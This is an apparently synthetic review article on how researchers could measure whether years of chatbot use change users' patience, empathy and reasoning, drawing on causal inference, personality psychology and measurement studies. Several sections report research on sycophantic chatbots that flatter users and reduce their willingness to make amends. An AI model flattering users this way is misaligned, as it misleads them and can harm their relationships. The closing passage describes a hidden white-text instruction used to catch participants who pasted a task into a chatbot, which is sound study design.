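# Measuring long-run changes in users' dispositions caused by conversational AI

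## What it would mean for chatbots to change their users

Conversational AI systems, or chatbots, are computer programs that reply to people in ordinary language. People use them to look things up, study, write and talk through personal troubles. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites surveys in which around a quarter of US adults and over half of UK adults reported using AI every day. Use on that scale has led psychologists and computer scientists to ask whether years of talking to chatbots change people's dispositions, meaning their lasting tendencies to think, feel or act in a certain way in certain kinds of situation. The usual examples are patience, empathy and careful reasoning. The research is young. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and most studies since then have followed people for minutes, days or weeks.

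### The claim and its parts

The claim that chatbots change their users means that a particular kind of use, over a particular period, shifts a particular disposition in particular people by some amount from where it would have been without that use.

The main difficulty is attributing a change to the chatbot, because people also change with age, work, children and illness. Suppose a woman scores 3.3 on a five-point patience questionnaire, talks to a chatbot every day for two years, and then scores 3.4. If she would have reached 3.6 without the chatbot, it made her 0.2 points less patient than she would have been, even though her score rose.

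Statisticians express this through potential outcomes, the results that the same person would have under two different courses of events. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote the effect on a person *u* as

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u)$$

where *Y* is the score, *t* the exposure (the "treatment") and *c* the alternative to it (the "control"). In the invented case this is 3.4 − 3.6. Nobody can observe both terms, since the woman either used the chatbot for those two years or did not. Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The usual way round it is to estimate an average over many people, some of whom supply information about the first term and others about the second.

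Even if a study finds no average change in empathy among chatbot users, some users may have become more empathetic and others less. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates this with an example of twenty Greek gods and a heart transplant. The transplant kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died, so its average effect is zero.

The other parts of the claim need the same care. In another of the textbook's examples, "the effect of aspirin" means little until someone specifies the dose, the duration and the alternative. "Chatbot use" is even vaguer, because one person may ask for recipes and another for comfort, and a product may behave differently after an update. The alternative matters just as much, and could be no AI at all, a search engine, a friend, or a chatbot with a different manner. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less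 satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned people for three weeks to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Researchers can compare the agreeable chatbot with the neutral one to help judge how developers should build chatbots, or with none to help judge whether people should use it at all.

The simple notation also assumes that one person's outcome does not depend on what other people do. That is doubtful for patience and empathy, because people exercise them with one another. Someone whose partner takes every quarrel to a chatbot may change even if they don't use one themselves.

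*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the outcome, a change in the person's life or character, from two things that are often used as proxies for it. A chatbot's repeated endorsement of its user is a fact about the system, and a growing habit of asking it for advice is a change in use. The paper also calls for researchers to specify what would count as a change for the worse, and why. This is not always obvious, since a person who loses patience with needless paperwork, for example, has arguably not changed for the worse.

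### Why anyone expects a change

Instant answers from chatbots might make users less patient. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) proposed two ways this could happen. First, people who see an assistant finish tasks in seconds may come to expect tasks to take less time, so unaided work feels more laborious and each task they hand over makes the next more tempting to hand over. Second, people learn what they are capable of by struggling with hard things, so someone who has not struggled has little basis for judging whether persisting will help. In their experiments, people who lost an AI assistant partway through a set of problems tended to skip more of the remaining ones, but the sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour and the test came immediately afterwards, so the results don't show whether the effect lasts. Skipping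 a fraction problem without penalty is also quite different from being impatient with a slow child.

In the same experiments, participants who said they had asked the assistant for hints skipped no more problems than people who had no assistant. This is encouraging, but these participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not explain the result. More speculatively, users might learn to be calmer from years of talking to a chatbot that keeps an even tone when asked the same thing for the fifth time. They might equally get used to a patience that no human listener can match.

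Sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users, may make those users less empathetic. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The sycophantic version mentioned the other party and their point of view less often, and its users became less willing to make amends. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such replies narrow users' attention to their own side, which would explain this change. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a different mechanism, in which a chatbot that seems to understand without effort raises the standard by which people judge their friends and family. Friends and family might also tell users when they are wrong, so weaker bonds with them would remove a check on the chatbot's influence.

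The evidence for the narrowing of attention is mixed. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no drop in perspective-taking after one sycophantic conversation. The results may differ partly because the studies compared sycophantic replies with different alternatives. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the non-sycophantic reply sided with a human consensus that the user was in the wrong, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot laid out several perspectives and took no side.

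Chatbots might also train empathy. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026), participants held practice conversations and an AI coach gave them feedback, such as suggesting that they acknowledge the other person's feelings and hold back unsolicited advice. They then did more of what the coach had recommended. They showed this skill in practice conversations, which leaves open whether people go on to use it at home, unprompted.

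The third worry concerns delegated thinking. People have long used tools for parts of their mental work, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. A student with a calculator, for example, still decides what to calculate. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts this with "cognitive surrender", in which a person hands over the reasoning itself and adopts the machine's output as their own answer with hardly any scrutiny. The distinction would explain why calculators and spreadsheets did not cause the loss of retained knowledge that the study reports for generative AI, although the study inferred surrender from patterns in students' results rather than observing their reasoning. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026) describes how surrender could become a habit. In its account, repetition trains people to ask the AI as soon as they meet a problem, before they start to deliberate,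 and trust in the AI speeds up this training.

A chatbot could instead give users practice at reflection by asking for their reasons first or arguing the other side. Liu and colleagues regard it as an open question whether such a Socratic assistant would keep the benefits of help without making users less persistent.

All these mechanisms, harmful or beneficial, imply that people will behave differently away from the chatbot. If instant answers erode patience as a disposition, people should be less patient in a queue or a long meeting, even some time after they stop using the chatbot. Few of the experiments so far have measured behavior away from the chatbot.

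### Why a single conversation cannot settle it

Developers mostly test chatbots one conversation at a time. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that such tests miss "longitudinal effects", which appear or grow only as people use a chatbot for longer. In their example, a user who alludes to depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation may just be curious, but the same ten allusions spread over ten weekly conversations may point to a worsening condition, even though the amount of text is similar. They sort longitudinal effects into four groups.

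| Group | Effects | Why one conversation does not reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| Socio-affective | Attachment to the chatbot; emotional dependence that displaces human company | Bonds strengthen as the system stores past exchanges; social habits shift only with sustained use |
| Cognitive | Loss of skill; misplaced trust | Skills fade through lack of practice; trust drifts as people get used to the system |
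| Epistemic | Entrenched delusions; converging opinions; persuasion spread over many sessions; drifting goals and values | Each step is small, and context builds up from one session to the next |
| Clinical | New or worsening mental illness; compulsive use | Onset and escalation show only in a sequence of observations |

The classification does not include patience or empathy by name. The nearest entries are loss of skill, displaced human company and drifting values. It is better read as a list of effects to look for than as a list of established ones. For example, it describes emotional dependence as emerging only with sustained use, but the support it cites includes work by Cheng and colleagues, whose experiments gave each participant a single reply or a single conversation.

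A one-conversation experiment can detect only a change of state, meaning a change in how someone thinks or feels at that moment. Multiplying that change by the number of conversations in a year won't reliably give the yearly effect, because repeated effects may add up, level off or fade. Ibrahim and colleagues saw more than one of these patterns over the same three weeks. Participants with the agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, while their mood after each session stayed flat or fell slightly.

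### Trials, field studies and simulated users

Studying people over time still doesn't reveal the missing half of Holland's formula, the outcome each person would have had under the alternative. The most reliable substitute is randomisation, in which the researcher assigns people to the exposure or the alternative by chance. Because the assignment doesn't depend on who is lonely, clever or short of time, the two groups in a large enough sample start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody measured. A later difference between them estimates the average effect of the exposure.

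In a study without randomisation, a correlation between heavy chatbot use and impatience could arise because chatbots make people impatient, because impatient people like chatbots, or because a stressful job produces both. Randomised trials can also contain such correlations. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the randomly assigned types of chatbot and conversation had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but because they set their own amount of use, this does not show that the extra use harmed them.

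Mitchell and colleagues compare three ways of gathering evidence over time, including trials and field studies. Trials isolate causes and let researchers pair conversation logs with established questionnaires. But participants drop out, those who remain know they are being recorded, and most trials last only weeks. Field studies, which analyse ordinary use through diaries or chat logs, cover many more people and more natural behaviour. But they cannot separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in people's lives, and companies hold most of the data.

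The remaining option is to simulate users by having a language model play a person through a long series of conversations. This lets researchers explore dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them, although the scenarios become unrealistic as they lengthen and the personas tend towards stereotype. Simulations are of limited use for studying dispositions because the simulated user's reactions come from a model's training and instructions. Researchers can use them to test how a chatbot responds to a user who grows steadily less patient, but not to establish that real users would grow less patient.

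### Reading the numbers

Studies of patience may count skipped problems, seconds of waiting or points on a questionnaire. To compare them, researchers convert differences into effect sizes. The commonest is *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. In the first experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who had lost their AI assistant skipped on average 0.20 of the final problems, and people who had never had one skipped 0.11. The standard deviations were 0.36 and 0.28, which combine to about 0.33. So

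$$d = \frac{0.20 - 0.11}{0.33} \approx 0.27$$

or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. By a common convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, a guide for researchers, warns that these labels are arbitrary and that a *d* of 0.1 would matter greatly if the outcome were suicide. Another way to picture *d* is to draw one person at random from each group. With bell-shaped scores and a *d* of 0.2, the person from the higher-scoring group comes out ahead about 56 times in 100, against 50 if the groups did not differ.

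Studies that relate a score to an amount of use often report β instead, the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs for each standard deviation of use. Some papers, including one by Cheng and colleagues, use β for differences in raw scale points, so readers need to check which meaning applies.

Any such figure comes from a sample and would differ in another sample. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) explains that if researchers repeated an experiment very many times, 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The interval for the *d* of 0.27 runs from 0.04 to 0.51, which is from almost no effect to a medium one.

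It also rests on a flawed comparison, as Liu and colleagues point out. They excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but the AI group could use the AI to solve them. The group without AI lost 43 of its 163 members and the AI group lost 6 of 191, so the groups were no longer as similar as random assignment had made them. A second experiment, which selected participants using a test taken before the AI was introduced, gave a *d* of 0.10 with an interval from −0.07 to 0.26. That is compatible with no effect on skipping and with an effect nearly as large as the first estimate.

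Researchers can also mislead themselves by measuring many things and reporting whichever changed. To guard against this, they can preregister a study by filing a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they collect the data, so that readers can check the results against the plan. Schubert and colleagues caution that preregistration does not fix poor choices in the plan. It also does not allow a three-week study to measure longer-run changes. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the agreeable chatbot became less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one, but they had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs to be tested in a further trial with the prediction registered in advance.

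## Dispositions, and how they differ from moods, skills and expectations

A disposition concerns what a person would do, so someone can have one without showing it. A patient man is still patient on a day when nothing goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) states the simplest analysis as a conditional: something is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M were C to occur.

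Everyday trait words don't specify the circumstances (C) or the behavior (M). "Patient" may mean that someone waits calmly in a queue, explains a sum to a child for the third time, or keeps working at a problem after two failed attempts. Researchers must specify which of these they mean before they can say that chatbots have made anyone less patient. People also behave less consistently than glass, so a person's disposition has to be stated as the probability of M given C.

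A change in how often C occurs is easy to mistake for a change in the disposition. Suppose a man loses his temper at one delay in five. With fifty delays a month, he has ten outbursts. If a chatbot takes over his paperwork and leaves him only twenty delays a month, he has four. His family may find him easier to live with, but his disposition hasn't changed, because he still loses his temper at one delay in five.

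Outside interference can also hide or imitate a disposition. In a standard philosophical example, packing material "masks" a glass's fragility by stopping it from breaking when struck, but the glass is still fragile. In the opposite case, a styrofoam dish is not fragile, but a man who hates styrofoam tears it apart whenever he hears someone strike it, so it behaves as if it were. A chatbot can hide a reader's carelessness by flagging every clause they would have missed. It can also make someone who feels little for a bereaved colleague seem warm by drafting a letter for them to send.

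Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck without packing, but not when struck with packing. Researchers can likewise include the presence or absence of AI in C. "Reads long reports when no AI is at hand" and "reads long reports when AI is at hand" are then separate tendencies, and a person can lose one and keep the other.

### One behaviour, six explanations

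Suppose a student who used to spend twenty minutes on a hard problem now gives up after five. A changed disposition is only one possible explanation.

| Explanation | What has changed | What would restore the twenty minutes |
|---|---|---|
| State | She is tired or irritable today | A night's sleep |
| Habit | Opening her laptop prompts her to ask the chatbot before she has thought about it | Working on paper, away from the cue |
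| Skill | She has forgotten the methods and runs out of things to try | Teaching and practice |
| Preference | She would rather spend the time on something else | A stronger reason to solve it herself |
| Belief about available help | She expects a chatbot to solve it in seconds | Learning that the chatbot is unavailable or unreliable |
| Disposition | She gives up sooner on difficult things in general | Probably nothing quick |

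Some of these categories overlap. A habit is a narrow disposition in which C is a single cue. Beliefs are harder to separate from dispositions. In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, the psychologist Mischel (2004) recalls proposing in the 1970s that psychologists describe people by their beliefs, expectations, goals, powers of self-control and interpretations of situations, instead of by trait adjectives. On that view, a lasting change in expectations may be what changes a disposition. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar change, in which AI shifts people's sense of how long a task should take. A student's belief that one particular chatbot can do her homework should end when her subscription does, but a general expectation that things take seconds could also affect how she cooks or talks with her grandfather.

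### Whether people are consistent enough to have dispositions

In the 1920s the psychologist Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of how 51 boys at a summer camp behaved in 21 situations, such as how much each boy talked at table. If some boys were more outgoing than others, those who were outgoing in one situation should have been outgoing in others. But the average correlation between situations was only about 0.14, where 0 means that behaviour in one situation gives no clue to behaviour in another and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. Later researchers kept getting similar results. In a 1968 book, Mischel concluded that psychologists had been looking for consistency in the wrong place, and many readers took the book to mean that situations govern behaviour and traits hardly matter.

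If that were right, an experiment in which chatbot users become less persistent at solving fraction problems would reveal very little about how they treat a slow colleague.

The usual reply is that single acts are a poor guide to a trait because mood, company and chance all affect them. Over many occasions these influences tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula, which is about a century old, gives the size of the gain. If single situations correlate at *r* on average, then two averages, each taken over *k* situations, correlate at

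$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With Newcomb's 0.14 and 21 situations, this comes to 0.77. People's behavior can therefore be only weakly consistent from one situation to the next, even when there are large and stable differences between people overall.

*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (Fleeson, 2004) defines a trait as the distribution of a person's states, meaning their behaviour at particular moments. In the kind of study it describes, people carry a handheld device for a few weeks and rate their current behaviour several times a day, from 1 to 7, on traits such as extraversion. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to another than people's averages differed from each other. Yet people's averages from one week correlated at about 0.9 with their averages from another. Fleeson concluded that the situationists were right about single moments and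 the trait psychologists were right about longer periods.

Other studies support both points. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites earlier work in which differences between people accounted for only 18 to 33% of the variation in momentary personality. *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?* reports correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between weekly averages of experiences related to neuroticism, extraversion and openness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, very few psychologists would now defend the situationists' strongest claims. Psychologists still disagree about exactly what averaged states capture, as *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* notes in applying Fleeson's approach to character traits.

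A correlation of 0.9 shows that people keep their places relative to one another. It would still be 0.9 if every participant had become a full point less patient, so it is not evidence against chatbots shifting a whole population. The distribution of a person's ratings can also change while their average stays the same. Someone who rates their patience at 5 on five occasions has the same average as someone who rates it at 6 on four occasions and 1 on the fifth, but people close to the second person would notice the difference.

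Averaging a person's behaviour discards information about why it varies. Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, draw a comparison with weather. It is useful to know that San Francisco is cooler than Los Angeles on the whole, but a meteorologist who studied only such averages would never understand why the weather changes. They looked for stable patterns within the variation, again at a summer camp, where observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded reactions to five kinds of event, such as teasing by another child or a warning from an adult. The researchers subtracted the usual reaction to each event, then compared each child's remaining pattern in one half of the observations with the pattern in the other half. If the remaining variation were noise, the two should not have matched. One child was far more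 verbally aggressive than the others when an adult gave a warning, but less so than average when another child made a friendly approach, and this child's patterns in the two halves had a correlation of 0.89. For another child, the correlation was 0.49.

Mischel and Shoda call these "if ... then" patterns. They matter for measuring chatbots' effects because a person might change in only one kind of situation, and an average over all situations would understate the change or miss it.

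### Splitting a score into trait, situation and error

Latent state–trait theory turns the distinction between traits and states into a statistical model. In the notation of *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*, a person's score on question *i* at time *t* is

$$Y_{it} = \xi_{it} + \zeta_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

where ξ is the trait, ζ the departure from it that belongs to the occasion, and ε the measurement error. The trait and the departure together make up the person's state. Suppose a woman whose usual level is 3.6 fills in a patience questionnaire after an hour in traffic, which lowers her score by 0.5, and misreads a question, which raises it by 0.1. She scores 3.2.

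To separate trait, situation and error, researchers need many people's answers to several questions on several occasions, because a single score can't be split. They attribute variation that recurs on every occasion to the trait, variation that the questions share on only one occasion to the situation, and the rest to error. If the trait accounts for 50% of the variation in scores, the situation for 30% and error for 20%, the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 (0.50 + 0.30). A highly reliable questionnaire can thus still produce scores that depend heavily on the day people filled it in. When *Longitudinal relation between state-trait maternal irritability and harsh parenting* applied such a model to mothers' irritability, the trait accounted for only about 32 to 45% of the variation in answers to individual questions.

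The trait in this model can change over a person's life. *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models* defines it as a person's true average at a given time, so the same woman may have a trait level of 3.6 this year and 3.3 in two years. The difference of −0.3 is the change in her disposition, but it does not show how much her disposition would have changed without the chatbot. Researchers can also use such models to study the spread of states, as *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models to Study Treatment-Induced Changes* did for the moods of smokers.

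The tutorial *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible* points out, however, that when researchers do not know what situation each person was in, the situation term combines the situation's effect on everyone with each person's own reaction to it. For example, traffic irritates most drivers, but some much more than others. Mischel and Shoda were looking for these individual reactions.

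Chatbots create a further difficulty because the model sorts influences by how constant they are. If a participant has a chatbot available every time they answer the questions, its influence never varies, and the model counts it as part of the trait. Researchers can correct this only by taking some measurements when the chatbot is unavailable.

### Three tests of a changed disposition

Three tests help to decide whether a change in behaviour reflects a change in disposition, though each can give the wrong answer. The change should appear with people and tasks unconnected to AI, continue after access to AI ends, and persist when incentives change.

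Someone may become curt with chatbots, dropping greetings and barking orders, yet remain as courteous as ever to people. They have acquired a real tendency, but it is not general rudeness, because its C includes "the listener is a machine". Whether such curtness spreads is disputed. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes two opposite possibilities: "practice", in which people who berate a chatbot become more likely to berate each other, and "relief", in which they get the anger out of their system. It considers practice better supported. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, see little evidence that people carry abuse of AI assistants over into real life. They cite a study in which users who were abusive towards robots also posted more abuse on Twitter in general, which its authors attributed to antisocial tendencies that differ from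 person to person.

Experiments have found some spread from how people treat bots to how they treat other people over very short periods. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), participants spent two and a half minutes writing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half the participants believed it was a person called Alex. Those who knew it was an AI were more demanding (β = 0.53), though not significantly less polite, and they then gave a stranger's caption lower ratings (*d* between 0.21 and 0.24). No group worked without a partner, so the difference may have arisen because working with "Alex" made people more generous, not because working with an AI made them harsher. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025), participants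 played a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate. The odds of cooperating with a new human partner were about half as high for participants who had played ten rounds against a supposed bot as for those who had faced a supposed human. The bots followed simple rules and did not converse.

These results extend to people unconnected to AI, but passing that test is not enough to show a changed disposition. Participants met the new person straight after the bot, so a passing mood could explain the results just as well.

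The same test can also miss a real change. Mischel gives the example of a person who is aggressive towards people he has power over and friendly to those who have power over him. If years of giving orders to chatbots made someone curt with waiters and call-centre staff, a researcher who observed them only among friends would miss the change. A better test would use situations that resemble chatbot use in the relevant respect, such as dealing with someone whose job is to help.

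The test of whether a change outlasts access to the AI suits a different case. A lawyer stops reading long judgments because an AI summarises them, but reads them again in a week when the service is down. She never lost the disposition to read when no AI is at hand, though the summaries masked it. Her conduct has still changed. If the service almost never fails, she may read a tenth of what she used to, which would affect her work and eventually her skill.

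A loss of skill can also pass this test. A man who has let a chatbot translate for him for ten years will read French slowly long after he stops using it, however willing he is to try. The test can also miss a real change in disposition, because dispositions can recover. If two years of instant answers make someone short-tempered and six months without those answers reverse the change, a researcher who first measures the person's temper after those six months will find no effect, although the person was short-tempered for much of the time before.

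A programmer who abandons a problem because a machine could solve it for a few cents may simply be economizing. Incentives help show whether he is. If he works through a similar problem in a job interview that forbids AI, he has lost neither the skill nor the ability to persist. Liu and colleagues found that people skip more problems once they lose an AI assistant, but the result is hard to interpret because pay did not depend on correct answers. Participants may have become less persistent, or only less willing to make an effort that earned them nothing extra.

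A large enough reward, however, will hide almost any disposition. An irritable waiter can be charming to a table that tips well. How strict the test should be depends on what one expects of character. *Lack of Character* (Doris, 2002) describes a traditional view that a good person behaves well even under heavy pressure, and argues that the situationist experiments undermine it. A less strict test would measure how much incentive a person needs. If the lawyer used to read twenty pages without pay and now wants ten dollars, something about her has changed, even though she still reads when paid. She may have become less patient, or her time may have become more valuable.

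The man with the rusty French passes all three tests. He reads slowly on paper and on a screen, he still reads slowly years after giving up the chatbot, and he would read slowly however much he was paid. Researchers who want to study willingness therefore have to measure ability separately.

### The parts of patience, empathy and careful reasoning

Patience covers at least three tendencies: waiting without getting upset, persisting with something difficult, and tolerating other people's slowness or mistakes. Liu and colleagues measured only persistence. These tendencies can vary independently. A nurse may stay calm with confused patients but swear at a slow computer, and a chatbot user could start giving up on crosswords sooner while staying just as patient with a toddler.

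Psychologists commonly divide empathy into a feeling and a way of thinking, which Harrell and Traeger call empathic concern (compassion for another person) and perspective-taking (the effort to see things as that person does). Both exist as traits that vary from person to person and as states directed at one individual. In their second experiment, Harrell and Traeger measured the states by asking participants how compassionate they felt towards the partner they were about to play with and how hard they were trying to see things from that partner's point of view. A skilled negotiator or a swindler does plenty of perspective-taking but may feel little concern. Similarly, a chatbot that keeps explaining the other side of a quarrel might improve users' perspective-taking without changing their concern.

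Expressing empathy is another skill. People can learn it from an AI coach without caring more about the friend they are comforting. Someone can also care a great deal and still say the wrong thing.

Careful reasoning likewise depends on both willingness and ability. *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* used a latent state–trait model that treated willingness to invest mental effort, avoidance of demanding tasks, and cognitive functioning as separate traits. The researchers expected that people more willing to invest effort would avoid demanding tasks less, but they built the model so that it could show otherwise. They assessed willingness with personality measures and avoidance from behaviour in a task, and what people report about their effort may differ from what they do when an easier option is available.

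Careful reasoning also includes checking, which chatbots may affect quite differently from the willingness to start. Someone who has often caught a chatbot inventing facts may become more suspicious of every text they read, including their own, but less willing to begin an argument from a blank page. If a researcher averaged the two tendencies into one score for careful reasoning, the score could stay the same even though both had changed.

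## Questionnaires and tasks for patience, empathy and reasoning habits

Researchers can measure how patient, empathetic or careful someone is by asking the person, asking somebody who knows them, or watching them do a task. Psychologists and economists developed nearly all of these questionnaires and tasks before chatbots existed. They designed most of the questionnaires to compare people with one another, and many of the tasks to demonstrate an effect that almost everybody shares, rather than to detect a change in one person.

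### Patience

A standard measure of patience is delay discounting, the fall in a reward's value to someone as the wait for it grows. The usual formula is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where *A* is the amount, *D* the delay in days, *V* what the delayed reward is worth to the person today, and *k* the person's discount rate. At *k* = 0.01, 100 units in 30 days are worth 100/1.3, or about 77, today. At *k* = 0.02 they are worth 100/1.6, or 62.5. Offered 70 now, the first person would wait and the second would take the money. According to *Delay Discounting of Monetary and Social Media Rewards*, this curve fits most data better than its rivals.

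Researchers infer a person's *k* from their choices. *Delay of Gratification, Delay Discounting and their Associations with Age* used a common questionnaire with 27 choices. One choice is between 68 Swiss francs today and 69 in 92 days, and another is between 14 today and 38 in 7 days. Setting the two options equal in the formula gives the *k* at which someone would have no preference, which is about 0.00016 for the first choice and 0.24 for the second. A person who takes the 68 francs but waits for the 38 has a *k* between these two values, and the remaining choices narrow the range. The researchers estimated *k* separately for small, medium and large rewards, then averaged the three estimates.

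Delay discounting scores are fairly stable. Gelino, Schlitzer and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of test-retest reliability and stability*, pooled 39 samples and found a correlation of 0.67 between people's scores on two occasions. The average score changed by a *d* of 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero. This gives chatbot researchers a benchmark, since the average score of a comparison group that simply takes the test twice should barely change. But discounting also varies with people's state. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* reports the effect named in its title and cites others, including effects of arousal. A researcher who tests people after lunch in January and before lunch in June may find them less patient only because they are hungrier.

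The money is often hypothetical, although *I want to media multitask and I want to do it now* cites earlier research that found no significant difference between real and hypothetical rewards. A bigger problem is that people have reasons other than impatience for taking money now. Someone who is behind with the rent may need the 68 francs today, and someone else may doubt that the experimenter will pay in 92 days.

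The Global Preference Survey, which economists ran with about 80,000 people in 76 countries, measures patience much more briefly, with two items. People rate, from 0 to 10, how willing they are to give up something good today to benefit more later. They also make five choices between a fixed sum today and a larger sum in a year. Each answer determines the next offer, so the choices can sort people into 32 levels. The patience score weights the choices at about 0.7 and the rating at about 0.3. Items this short fit easily into a large panel study, but a single rating is poorly suited to detecting a small change.

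These measures show whether someone chooses to wait, but not how they behave while waiting. Researchers mostly use questionnaires for that. The psychologist Sarah Schnitker's patience scale has separate statements about patience with other people, in everyday delays such as queues, and through long hardships.

Persistence tasks come closer to measuring patience with hard problems. Researchers may give people difficult anagrams and time how long they keep trying, or count skipped problems, as Liu and colleagues did. These tasks correlate weakly with other measures. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, an anagram task, a waiting task and an attention task were all unrelated to how much self-control people said they had, and a new task designed for the study correlated with self-reports at only 0.19. *Do Behavioral Measures of Self-Control Assess Construct-Level Variance?* likewise found mostly small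 correlations among waiting, persistence and willpower measures. Researchers can also treat effort like delay and measure how much extra reward a person wants for harder work. Escobar, Morales-Chainé and colleagues (2023), in *Moderate Stability among Delay, Probability, and Effort Discounting in Humans*, knew of no earlier study of whether such scores stay stable over time.

These kinds of patience make different demands. Choosing 69 francs over 68 takes a single decision, whereas patience with a forgetful parent means calmly answering the same question several times in an afternoon, and persistence with a hard problem depends partly on whether the person expects to solve it. *Hunger increases delay discounting* cites some evidence for a common element: people who discounted money steeply tended to do the same with food, music, films and books. But in *Impulsivity is a stable, measurable,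 and predictive psychological trait*, Huang, Luan and colleagues (2024) gave 1,676 people 48 measures of impulsivity and found that the discounting scores formed a separate group, largely distinct from what the questionnaires had in common.

Researchers studying chatbots should therefore choose a measure that suits the mechanism they are testing. If instant answers shorten the time people are willing to spend on a problem, the change could appear in a persistence task without affecting *k*. An unchanged *k* would then be weak evidence that chatbots do not affect patience.

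### Empathy

The best-known empathy questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in the early 1980s. People rate how well each of its 28 statements describes them, from 0 to 4. The statements are divided into four groups of seven, and each group is scored separately from 0 to 28.

| Subscale | What its statements are about |
|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | Trying to see every side of a disagreement |
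| Empathic concern | Feeling tender or protective towards people in trouble |
| Fantasy | Getting absorbed in the characters of novels and films |
| Personal distress | Feeling helpless or panicky in other people's emergencies |

Adding the four scores together makes little sense, because panicking at the sight of an accident would raise a person's total. Perspective-taking is the relevant score for the worry that flattering chatbots narrow people's attention to their own side.

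People who say they try to see the other side may not succeed. *People have modest, not good, insight into their face recognition ability* cites a synthesis of research from many fields in which people's ratings of their abilities correlated with their performance at 0.29 on average. A sycophantic chatbot could make self-ratings less accurate, because repeatedly telling users how considerate they are might raise their questionnaire scores without making them any kinder.

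Empathic-accuracy tasks test empathy without asking participants to describe themselves. Researchers film a volunteer talking about a personal experience. The volunteer then watches the recording and notes what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. Participants watch the same recording and guess the volunteer's thoughts or feelings at those moments, and judges score how closely each guess matches the volunteer's note. In another version, the volunteer and the participants both rate the volunteer's mood continuously, and researchers correlate the two sets of ratings.

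These tasks measure what people can do when asked to pay attention. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) describes a study of people with "dark" traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. Those traits were unrelated to performance on reliable empathy tasks but strongly related to self-reported empathy, which suggests that such people are able to empathise but not disposed to. If years of chatbot use made someone stop trying to work out how a friend feels, an empathic-accuracy task might not detect the change.

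Friends and partners see how a person behaves unprompted, on many occasions. There is little direct evidence on how well their ratings would work in chatbot studies, but research in schools is encouraging. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* compared a behavioural task with questionnaires in low-income French schools. Teachers' ratings had the highest correlations with pupils' behaviour and school outcomes, although researchers had expected them to be the worst measure. Partners' ratings have their own bias, however. Someone who resents the hours their husband spends with a chatbot may blame it whenever he is irritable. Researchers running a trial would ideally keep raters from knowing who had used what, but this is hard when raters live with the participants.

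Researchers can also have people write to someone who is upset or has made a mistake, and ask judges to rate the replies. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, used such a task to test whether how people treat a chatbot carries over to how they treat other people. They recruited 200 American workers with supervisory duties and randomly assigned them to praise ChatGPT, blame it, express anger at it or stay neutral while it helped them with two tasks. The main task was to write a public statement for a company whose toy had made children ill. Participants then had five minutes, without using AI, to answer an email from Jamie, a subordinate who admitted forgetting a testing step before a product release. To catch anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", and they excluded the nineteen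 replies that contained it.

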